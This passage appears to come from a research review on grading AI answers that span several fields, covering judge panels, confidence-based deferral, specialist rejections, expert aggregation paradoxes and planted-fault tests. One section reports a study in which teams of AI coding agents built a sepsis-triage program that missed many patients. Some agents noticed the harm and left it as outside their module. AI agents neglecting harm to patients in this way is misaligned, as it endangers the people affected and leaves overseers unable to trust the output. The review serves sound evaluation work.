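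Disagreement within a panel is one possible signal for sending a case to a person. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A developer who sent every disputed pair to a person would catch about 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but the person would have to review 68% of the pairs. The other 29 errors would get through because all nine judges agreed on the same wrong label.

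Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that lets the developer choose an error rate in advance. The judge compares two answers and gives a confidence score, and its verdict counts only if the score is above a threshold. The method sets the threshold as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred comparisons with human verdicts, and run the judge on them.
2. Start with a very high threshold, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it.
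3. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the small sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as the upper limit stays below the chosen error rate.

For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 20 of 200 comparisons above a threshold, the observed disagreement rate is 10%, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 13%. A developer who can tolerate 15% disagreement could accept that threshold, but one who can tolerate only 10% could not.

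Cases below the threshold go to a stronger, more expensive judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the method leaves the case undecided. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system decided 63.2% of the comparisons. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, in line with the 90% the method guarantees. GPT-4, the strongest of the three judges, made only 17.5% of the decisions. When GPT-4 decided every comparison, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time.

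The guarantee has two weaknesses for hybrid outputs. First, it concerns agreement with people, so if the people who supplied the verdicts overlooked a broken link, the judge can meet the target by making the same mistake. Second, it is an average, like an overall catch rate, so a judge with a target of 85% agreement could be wrong on every case that depends on a broken link and still meet the target if such cases are rare.

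Deferral also requires someone who is free to take the case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems in which human experts have limited capacity, so whether it is worth sending them another case depends on how many are already waiting. A threshold chosen when few cases are waiting may defer too many when the queue is long.

### Confidence outside a judge's domain

Most deferral rules depend on the judge being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment, judges graded much worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. If their confidence fell as much as their accuracy, a confidence threshold would catch the problem.

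Judges tend to be overconfident even on familiar kinds of work. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo how confident it was in its choices between chatbot answers, its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average. They reduced this to under 10 points by prompting the model several times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and using the agreement among its replies as the confidence score. Their method also worked on answers from models that weren't in the calibration data, but they didn't test it on a new domain.

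In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains including school maths, code, summaries and reading comprehension. They then corrected each judge's probabilities using labelled examples from one domain and applied the same correction in another.

The judges' uncorrected probabilities were poor. The researchers scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The eight judges in the main test, all small open models, averaged 0.414. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232, barely better than always answering 50%. Two of the domains used rough labels based on word overlap, which would make any judge look somewhat worse.

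A correction learned in one domain often failed in another. A standard two-parameter correction made the probabilities worse in 34% of transfers, while a simpler one-parameter correction fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new domain made them worse in only 9%. Corrections from other domains also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse on average, but using 16 labelled examples from the new domain improved them in every transfer.

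A developer who wants a guarantee needs some labels from the new domain. Suppose all the new cases look alike and the judge gives them all the same score. The share of correct answers could be 25% or 75%. Without labels, the data would look the same either way, so any method must report the same probability in both situations and will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that no method can guarantee calibrated confidence in a new domain from unlabelled cases alone without further assumptions about how the domains are related.

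Better probabilities don't automatically lead to better deferral either. In one test, the researchers accepted a case only if the judge's probability was at least 50%. Correcting the probabilities with data from other domains cut the share of accepted cases from 74% to 37% and raised the total penalty for errors and deferrals by 44%. This kind of correction usually keeps cases in the same order, so it can't help a judge that scores a faulty answer above a sound one.

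That is a particular worry for hybrid outputs. A judge that checks the newsletter's arithmetic and its prose may be rightly confident about both, and nothing in those two checks would lower its confidence in the whole. Every case in this study belonged to a single domain, so it doesn't show how confidence behaves on hybrid outputs. It does suggest labelling a small sample of them and using that sample, instead of the separate parts, to set the deferral threshold.

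### Responsibility for the whole answer

Dividing work among several AI agents can leave nobody checking the result as a whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, though they looked at teams that did a task together, not graders. In their main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

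Either a single agent did the whole task, or a manager divided it among eight coders who each wrote one module. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

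The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. They had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone tested the complete program, discovered that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Team members did all three less often. They also sometimes noticed the harm but treated it as outside their assigned module.

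The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team across all five models, and how much of that improvement disappears when the runs compared have the same record of testing, discovering and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught (points) | Share of gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13, not significant | 74% |
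| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious within their own modules. Having agents review each other's modules didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap either.

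The explanation is less certain than the effect of the safety lead, which the researchers tested directly. They didn't control whether agents tested or fixed the program, and the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Combining the lead and the specification was again the most reliable remedy.

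Applying this to graders is an inference, and part of the mechanism may not carry over, because a unit test can't leave a problem to someone else and LLM judges usually don't know which other graders will examine an answer. But the work is divided in a similar way. Graders that each receive one part are like coders who never run the complete program, and none of them is assigned to check for faults between the parts.

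The equivalent of a safety lead would be one grader that receives the whole answer, is responsible for checking that its parts fit together, and can reject it. The failure of the review arrangements suggests that telling every grader to "also consider the whole answer" would be a poor substitute. The single grader needs the power to reject because, in a majority vote among nine judges, a grader that correctly spotted the newsletter's broken link would lose eight to one.

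## Human specialists who can only rule answers out

A grader responsible for a whole answer has to understand all of it, and for some questions nobody can. But specialists can often still rule out wrong answers. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may be certain that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such rejections to estimate a model's accuracy when nobody can supply the right answers.

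### Estimating accuracy from rejections

The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, a program picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the right option, which gives the developer an ordinary label. A "no" only rules out one option, and researchers call this a complementary label.

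Let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy, and q the share of "no" labels for which the model avoided the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and because the program picked the specialist at random, the chance that the "no" concerned this particular option is 1 in K − 1. So

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

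and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, the model's accuracy, A, is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 0.7. Counting gives the same result. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly gets 30 wrong. A third of those wrong answers, 10, match the ruled-out option, so the model avoids it on the other 90 questions.

A "no" carries less information than a right answer. With n "no" labels, the estimate's variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels, so a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" labels to get the same precision. In the example, this is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many.

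The result is an average, and many individual mistakes stay hidden. With four options, one random question exposes half of the model's wrong answers, because the specialist rejects the model's choice a quarter of the time and confirms a different option another quarter of the time. With 16 options, the share exposed falls to an eighth.

A developer testing a single model could learn more by always asking the specialist whose field the model chose, since a reliable "yes" or "no" would settle whether that answer was right. But labels from random questions don't depend on the model, so the developer can reuse them to test other models.

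### Tests in medicine, finance and agent design

In their experiments, Yin and colleagues used datasets with known answers and generated the specialists' replies from the answer keys instead of asking real specialists. The results show whether the statistics work, but not whether real specialists would give reliable replies.

Estimates from "no" labels were accurate on four-option medical exam questions. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5-nano's estimated accuracy was 92.7% from 300 "no" labels and 92.9% from 300 ordinary labels. Its accuracy on the whole dataset was 92.7%. Estimates from "no" labels were much less stable on MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark from which the researchers took questions with ten options. With 300 labels of each kind, their standard deviation between runs was 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for estimates from ordinary labels.

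Two other tests were closer to the intended use. In one, a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. In the other, it read Japanese financial reports and identified which of 16 industries each company belonged to, so the specialists would be industry analysts. The "combined" column uses both kinds of label and gives more weight to the more precise estimate. The figures in brackets are standard deviations within a run.

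| Test | Ordinary labels | "No" labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (±1.0) | 68.8% (±1.1) | 69.7% (±0.7) |
| 496 financial reports | 19.4% (±7.1) | 10.8% (±16.5) | 18.0% (±6.5) |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% (±2.9) | 26.6% (±5.9) | 22.6% (±2.6) |

Adding the "no" labels made the estimate clearly more precise in medicine but helped little in finance. If a program asks one random analyst about each of 496 reports, it should get about 31 "yes" replies and 465 "no" replies. Roughly 71 "no" labels are worth one ordinary label, so those 465 replies are worth only six or seven ordinary labels.

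Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. They took two programs, ADAS and AFlow, that search for good workflows (sequences of prompts and model calls) by testing candidates and building on those that score well. They scored each candidate on how often it avoided ruled-out options, rather than how often it gave the right answer. On medical abstracts, ADAS found a workflow that first lists the medical principles in the text and then uses that list to classify the abstract.

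| Test | ADAS, scored by q | ADAS, scored by estimated A | AFlow, scored by q | AFlow, scored by estimated A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

Both programs beat a set of hand-designed workflows when guided by the better of the two scores. The comparison doesn't include the same searches guided by ordinary labels, so it can't show how much worse the results are with the weaker signal.

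Converting q into A multiplies both random error and real differences by K − 1, so on the same labels both scores rank candidates in the same order. The researchers attribute the differences between the two scores to the larger random error, but the differences must come from elsewhere, perhaps from chance in the search or from how the programs use the size of a score.

### When a rejection can mislead

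The formula assumes that rejected options are wrong. Suppose a model is right on 70% of 4,000 four-option questions, and specialists reject a right answer 10% of the time. The program sends 1,000 of the questions to the specialist whose option is right, and those specialists reject 100 right answers. The other 3,000 rejections are correct.

The model avoids the ruled-out option in 2,700 of the 3,000 correct rejections. In the 100 mistaken rejections, the ruled-out option is the correct answer, so the model avoids it only when it answers wrongly. That happens 30 times if its errors are unrelated to the specialists'. So q is 2,730/3,100, or 88.1%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 64% instead of 70%. A perfect model would score about 90% by the same formula.

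The choice of specialist also has to be random. Yin and colleagues warn against asking people to name the most plausible wrong option, because models tend to choose the same ones. If all 30 wrong answers in every 100 matched the ruled-out options, q would be 0.7 and the estimated accuracy would be only 10%, when the true accuracy is 70%.

Each option also has to belong to exactly one field. If a cancer drug damages the heart, the cardiologist and the oncologist might both say "yes", or each might say "no" and leave it to the other. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that fields can overlap and that experts can be biased or unsure. They suggest adapting existing statistical methods for biased, noisy or multiple complementary labels.

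The requirement for a fixed list of options is harder to relax. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be turned into multiple choice. When a service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the bug comes from theirs. But if one component sends distances in miles and another expects kilometres, each may work as its engineers intended, so each team can truthfully say that its component has no bug.

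If specialists correctly reject every option but one in a multiple-choice question, the remaining option must be right. But a free-form answer like the charity's newsletter can still be wrong when every specialist correctly reports no fault in their own field. A developer could add "the fault lies between the parts" as another option, but someone competent would then have to confirm or reject it.

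### Questions that belong to several fields

Philosophers have examined what a specialist should do with such questions. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. One example is the question of what caused the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, among other fields.

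Epistemic trespassing means passing judgment in a field where one lacks expertise, as the chemist Linus Pauling did when he claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Hybridized questions make it easy to trespass without noticing. Ballantyne's argument runs as follows:

1. Expertise in a field requires enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret that evidence.
2. Answering a hybridized question reliably takes the evidence and skills of every field involved.
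3. A specialist who knows that a question is hybridized, and that they lack what another field provides, therefore has reason to be less confident in their answer.
4. The exception is a specialist with good reason to think that the gap doesn't matter.

The argument depends on how often the exception applies. Ballantyne considers three possible excuses. A specialist might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but an outsider is badly placed to know that. They might say that evidence from their own field settles the question, but that doesn't easily explain why experts still debate it. Or they might say that their skills carry over to the other field.

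Ballantyne's case against this last excuse is mostly empirical. Skills transfer between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when researchers changed the depth of an underwater target. Transfer to very different tasks is much less reliable, and people can apply a familiar method where it makes no sense. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. Even a specialist whose skills do transfer may lack the other field's evidence.

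Ballantyne concludes that specialists should usually either learn the other field or give confident answers only to narrower questions within their own. Dividing an answer among specialised graders resembles the second option, and it too can leave the original question unanswered. The narrower questions can also be hybridized themselves.

Specialists can avoid part of this problem by making conditional judgments. Ballantyne allows them to say that *if* another field establishes one thing, then something else follows, and counts this as a claim within their own field. In the e-scooter example, a statistician could judge a link between two parts without knowing whether the city's records are right, by saying that if trips rose faster than injuries, each trip became safer.

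### Replies to Ballantyne

Some replies defend crossing into other fields. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they add that outsiders need a good sense of how to defer and to whom. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) argues for a more charitable view of trespassing, along with public education that helps people recognise false information.

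DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that trespassing is wrong because experts abuse their authority over people who can't check what they say. He considers it wrong even if the expert doesn't realise they are doing it. A developer who receives a single "pass" from a specialist is in a similar position to those people, because the verdict doesn't show which parts of the answer the specialist was competent to judge. Asking specialists to state which parts they checked would help.

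It can also be unclear whose field a question belongs to. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks why questions about religion should belong to philosophers when clergy and sociologists study it too. Disputes like this affect Yin and colleagues' method because someone has to decide which specialist is responsible for each option.

If specialists disagree, the developer may want to decide between them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that outsiders who do this, for instance by judging which expert has the worse conflict of interest, do something very close to trespassing themselves. A developer could avoid judging each dispute by setting a rule in advance, such as giving each specialist the final say within their own field.

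### When expert rights conflict with unanimity

Dietrich and List (2004) prove in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that this rule can conflict with the rule that a group should accept whatever all its members accept, which seems just as reasonable. Their result extends the economist Amartya Sen's "liberal paradox", in which respecting individual rights can conflict with what everyone prefers.

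In their example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, and the other half on whether emissions above it would cause global warming.

| Members | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on their effect | False | True | False |

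Each member's judgments are consistent. If each group has the final say on its own proposition, the committee accepts that emissions are above the threshold and that this would cause warming. Together these imply that there will be warming, which every member rejects, so the committee has to overrule either some of its experts or all of its members.

The same could happen to a panel grading a medical report. The statisticians might accept the trial's figures but doubt that the drug would help ordinary patients. The doctors might accept that it would help if the figures were right, but doubt the figures. The whole panel would then reject the recommendation, even though the relevant experts had approved each step.

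Dietrich and List show that no rule can always produce consistent group judgments if all of these conditions hold:

- Members may hold any complete and consistent set of judgments on the propositions under discussion.
- At least two members, or two separate subgroups, each have the final say on at least one proposition.
- The group accepts whatever its members unanimously accept.
- The propositions are connected. For any two of them, one can take a position on each (accepting or rejecting it) and find other judgments that fit either position alone but not both together.

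In the example, the additional judgment is that there will be no warming. This is compatible with emissions being above the threshold, or with the claim that such emissions would cause warming, but not with both. The proof generalises this to a case where every member accepts the additional judgments and the two members with expert rights each accept one of the conflicting positions. The group must then accept all of these judgments, even though they cannot all be true.

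The conflict disappears if even one member defers to the others on everything in their fields, because a consistent member who does so can't join a unanimous judgment that contradicts the experts. It also disappears if one member takes no position that could conflict with the others' expert judgments. Specialists who judge only their own part take no such position, and neither do programs such as unit tests, so the paradox mainly concerns people or LLM judges who form a view of the whole answer. A panel in which only one grader has a guaranteed final say also avoids the paradox, because the theorem requires at least two such graders.

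When the conflict does occur, the better choice depends on how reliable the members are outside their own fields. Dietrich and List leave this open, but a simple calculation shows what is at stake. Treat each half of the committee as one judge, and assume that the two propositions are independent and start out as likely to be true as false. Each judge is right 90% of the time about its own proposition and 60% about the other's, with independent errors. After one judge accepts a proposition in its own field and the other rejects it, the odds that the proposition is true are

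(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6 to 1

Each of the two propositions has an 86% probability of being true, so the probability that both are true is 73%. The unanimous rejection of warming is therefore probably a mistake. If the judges were right 90% of the time about both propositions, the probability that both are true would be 25%. A unanimous verdict deserves less trust when it depends on each specialist's doubts about the other's field.

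### Specialists who confer

Ballantyne suspects that answering most important questions requires trespassing, and suggests never doing it alone. A colleague from the other field can test an answer and point out what it misses. In the newsletter case, an accountant knows that the figures are sums of money, and an editor knows that readers will take "one in four of our neighbours" to mean people. Either could find the fault if the other explained what they knew. But Ballantyne points out that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a colleague represents the other field well.

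There is some support for this approach from AI agents. Exchanging messages helped agents that compared papers with their code avoid false alarms. There is less evidence about people. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews randomised experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies, and notes that there has been little causal research on peer review.

*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports an experiment on how reviewers of early-stage biomedical research proposals respond to each other's scores. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools reviewed 47 proposals. They first gave their own scores, then saw scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to anonymous reviewers in the same discipline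 or a different one, and could revise their own.

Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* reports that women were 13.9% more likely than men to update their scores, and that very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than others. Such differences can give some reviewers more influence than their knowledge of a proposal justifies. Suppose a highly cited reviewer gives a proposal 7 and won't change it, while a colleague moves from 3 to 5. The average rises from 5 to 6, though neither has learned anything about the proposal.

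The experiment is only indirect evidence about hybrid outputs. Reviewers received invented scores, so those who moved towards them couldn't have been responding to anything another expert had noticed. The accountant and the editor also need to tell each other how a finding in one field affects a conclusion in the other, which they can't do with scores alone. An earlier draft, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, says it is unclear whether experts should evaluate complex work independently or together.

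A panel can have its specialists record separate verdicts before they exchange reasons. If the accountant first passes the newsletter but rejects it after talking to the editor, the two verdicts and the reason for the change show which connection the separate checks missed. If the accountant gives no new reason for the change, the developer can treat the agreement as possible social influence rather than a second opinion.

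## How to test for errors that no grader is placed to catch

Graders might catch more broken links if the specialists conferred, if each specialist received the whole answer, or if one generalist replaced them all. The studies described so far used different material, so they can't show which arrangement works best. A developer can find out by planting known faults in sound answers and counting how many each arrangement catches.

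### Four versions of each answer

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether they can leave a phone contract without paying a fee, and attaches the contract and their bills. The bills were £40 a month in 2024, £43 in 2025 and £46 in 2026. The tester writes a sound answer and makes three copies, each with one fault.

| Version | Arithmetic | Contract | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Your bill rose 15% in two years, from £40 to £46. | Clause 8 lets you leave free of charge if it rises more than 10% in one year. | It didn't rise that much in either year, so clause 8 doesn't apply. |
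| Arithmetic fault | Your bill rose 18% in two years, from £40 to £46. | Same | Same |
| Contract fault | Same | Clause 8 lets you leave free of charge if it rises more than 12% in one year. | Same |
| Link fault | Same | Same | It rose by more than that, so you can leave free of charge. |

An arithmetic specialist can check the first sentence against the bills, and a contract specialist can check the second against the contract. In the version with the link fault, both sentences are right, but the conclusion treats a two-year rise as a one-year rise.

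Someone competent in both fields should first confirm that each version has only the intended fault. Graders should then receive the versions separately and in random order, because seeing two side by side would reveal the change. The test also needs harmless edits, such as changing "£46" to "£46.00". A grader that rejects these more often than the originals is reacting to differences that don't matter.

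*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used a similar design to test judges of AI agents that work with patient records. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct runs, each with one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six LLM judges graded the originals and the copies.

When the judges received only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They flagged about the same share of the faulty runs whose final answer hadn't changed, so the catch rate alone would have credited them with catching over half of these faults. Ghafouri therefore subtracts the false alarms:

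discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of matching sound versions flagged

For those runs, the result was −1 percentage point. It had to be close to zero, because a judge that receives identical material for both versions cannot tell them apart. When the judges also received the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record system's responses, discrimination across all the faults averaged 75 points.

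Like the answer-only judges, specialists that each receive only one sentence of the phone answer should have a discrimination of about zero on link faults. A clearly higher figure would mean the test leaked information, perhaps because the tester also edited one of the sentences.

### Four arrangements of graders

The tester gives every version to each of these arrangements:

- specialists who receive only their own part and its source
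- specialists who receive the whole answer and both sources
- one generalist who receives the whole answer and both sources
- specialists who receive everything and confer before deciding

In each arrangement, an answer fails if any grader rejects it, so false alarms add up. If two specialists each independently reject 5% of sound answers, together they reject almost 10%.

The tester should also check that the specialists are better than the generalist in their own fields. In Ghafouri's experiment, MedGemma 27B, a model trained for medicine, scored 73 points on discrimination, while Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size, scored 81. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge given the same material missed any.

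The tester has to choose between giving the generalist all the criteria at once and splitting them up. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, compared these options. They used five models to score four sets of answers that experts had already scored. On two sets, they compared a single rubric with one split into weighted subcriteria. On the other two, they compared a single rubric with checking each required item in a separate call.

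The table shows the average gap between the model's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scoring scale, for two of the five models.

| Answers and method of splitting | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, single rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, subcriteria | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 18.0% |
| Responses to harmful requests, subcriteria | 9.8% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 38.7% |
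| Biology questions, item by item | 12.0% | 14.4% | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| DNA-ordering tasks, item by item | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

All five models made larger errors with subcriteria than with a single rubric on both sets. Checking item by item helped the three smaller models on the biology questions, some of which had more than 20 required items, but it didn't help GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. On the DNA-ordering tasks, it made all five models less accurate. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt.

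The result for subcriteria doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the researchers also tuned the weights on 85 synthetic answers, and they suspect that the weights fitted those answers too closely. The models are also old, and a grader with accurate overall scores may still miss broken links. Still, the results are a reason to start the generalist with a single rubric that includes the link as one of its criteria.

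### What different results would mean

The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. They give the share of each version that each arrangement rejected, out of 100 sets of four.

| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Sound (false alarms) | Arithmetic fault | Contract fault | Link fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, own part only | 6% | 92% | 84% | 6% |
| Specialists, whole answer | 10% | 88% | 80% | 35% |
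| One generalist | 8% | 75% | 60% | 48% |
| Specialists who confer | 12% | 90% | 83% | 66% |

After subtracting false alarms, specialists who see only their own part score zero at detecting link faults, specialists who see the whole answer score 25 points, the generalist scores 40, and specialists who confer score 54.

The specialists did slightly worse on arithmetic and contract faults when they received the whole answer. If a larger test confirmed this, it would suggest that the extra material had swayed their verdicts. The same thing may have happened in Ghafouri's study, where judges that received the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and the system's responses were 18 points worse at detecting misreported clinical values.

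Specialist graders that see the whole answer may miss links between its parts because they don't look for them or because they don't know enough about the other field. The tester can find out which by repeating the test and telling the graders to check whether the conclusion follows from both parts. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that prompting two models to verify raised their detection rate for known manuscript errors from 12.1% to 22.2%. With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any of the errors that reversed a trend.

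If the instruction doesn't help, letting the graders confer might, because each specialist can supply knowledge the other lacks. But if conferring raises the rejection rate as much for sound answers as for answers with link faults, it has made the graders stricter without making them better at detecting those faults.

The graders' explanations can also show whether a grader missed an error or detected it but didn't count it as a fault. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge had pointed out that a reported value contradicted the patient record. Clearer instructions about what counts as a fault might correct such verdicts, but they wouldn't help a judge that hadn't detected the contradiction.

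In the illustrative table, the generalist is good at links but weaker on the separate parts. A developer could keep the specialists for the parts and use the generalist only for the links, but would have to test this combination for false alarms too.

As with the judge of AI-written research, false alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 1% of 1,000 answers had a link fault and the rest were sound, the conferring specialists would flag about 7 faulty answers and 119 sound ones. Ghafouri's strongest judge raised far fewer false alarms, but only 25% of its warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

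### How many faults to plant

A developer with graders for seven domains has 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs of domains to test. For a catch rate c measured on n planted faults, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

With 100 link faults per pair and a catch rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 10 percentage points either way. The test could distinguish a pair with a 60% catch rate from one with 90%, but not from one with 65%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 faults per pair, or nearly 7,800 in total.

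Combining all 2,100 link faults gives an overall catch rate to within about 2 percentage points, but this average could hide a pair on which the graders catch almost nothing. A single pair with an unusual catch rate isn't strong evidence of a real difference, because even if all 21 pairs had the same true rate, about one would fall outside its margin of error by chance.

With 100 answers for each of 21 pairs, and four versions of each answer, there are 8,400 versions to grade. Grading each version under four arrangements takes 33,600 decisions. This is practical for LLM judges, since Ghafouri collected 32,112 verdicts. Human specialists would have to grade a random subset.

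Comparing arrangements of graders on the same faults takes fewer cases than using separate faults for each. In the illustrative table, the conferring specialists caught 66 link faults and the generalist caught 48. If the specialists caught 24 that the generalist missed, and missed 6 that it caught, the 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. With a separate set of 100 faults for each arrangement, the margin would be 13.5 points.

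Planting several faults in one original answer takes less work than writing new answers, but each extra fault adds less information. If 100 faults come from 20 originals, five in each, and results within an original have a correlation of 0.2, the faults give as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 56, independent ones. (The same formula reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two votes.) The margin of error grows from 10 points to 13.

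The types of fault should also be balanced across domains, or one pair of domains could look safer only because its faults were easier to catch. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) planted 523 errors of each of four types, spread across six domains. For link faults, the types might include a wrong time period, a wrong group of people and an unsupported cause.

### Covering many conditions with few tests

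The catch rate may also depend on how an answer presents a fault. The answer could be long or short, have a table or not, and put the two parts close together or far apart. Ten such yes-or-no features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to test with 100 faults each.

Software engineers deal with this problem through interaction testing, also called combinatorial testing. They choose tests that together include every combination of values for any two or three features, rather than every combination of all the features. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to assess language models this way.

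Six tests are enough to cover every pair of values for ten yes-or-no features. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give this example, in which each column is a feature and 1 means yes:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
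| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Test 1 has every feature, so it covers "yes, yes" for every pair. In tests 2 to 6, each feature appears exactly twice, and no two features appear in the same two tests. So for any two features, each appears without the other in at least one test. Between them, they appear in at most four of these five tests, so at least one test has neither.

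This method stops at ten features because there are only ten ways to choose two tests out of five. In general, N tests can cover at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) yes-or-no features, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Five tests can cover only four features, so ten features need at least six tests. Seven tests can cover 15 features.

Interaction testing works well when most faults depend on only a few conditions, as when a program crashes only if pressure is low and volume is high. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) collects evidence on how many conditions real faults involve. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to determine this. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of those faults, and the most complex one needed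 four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six.

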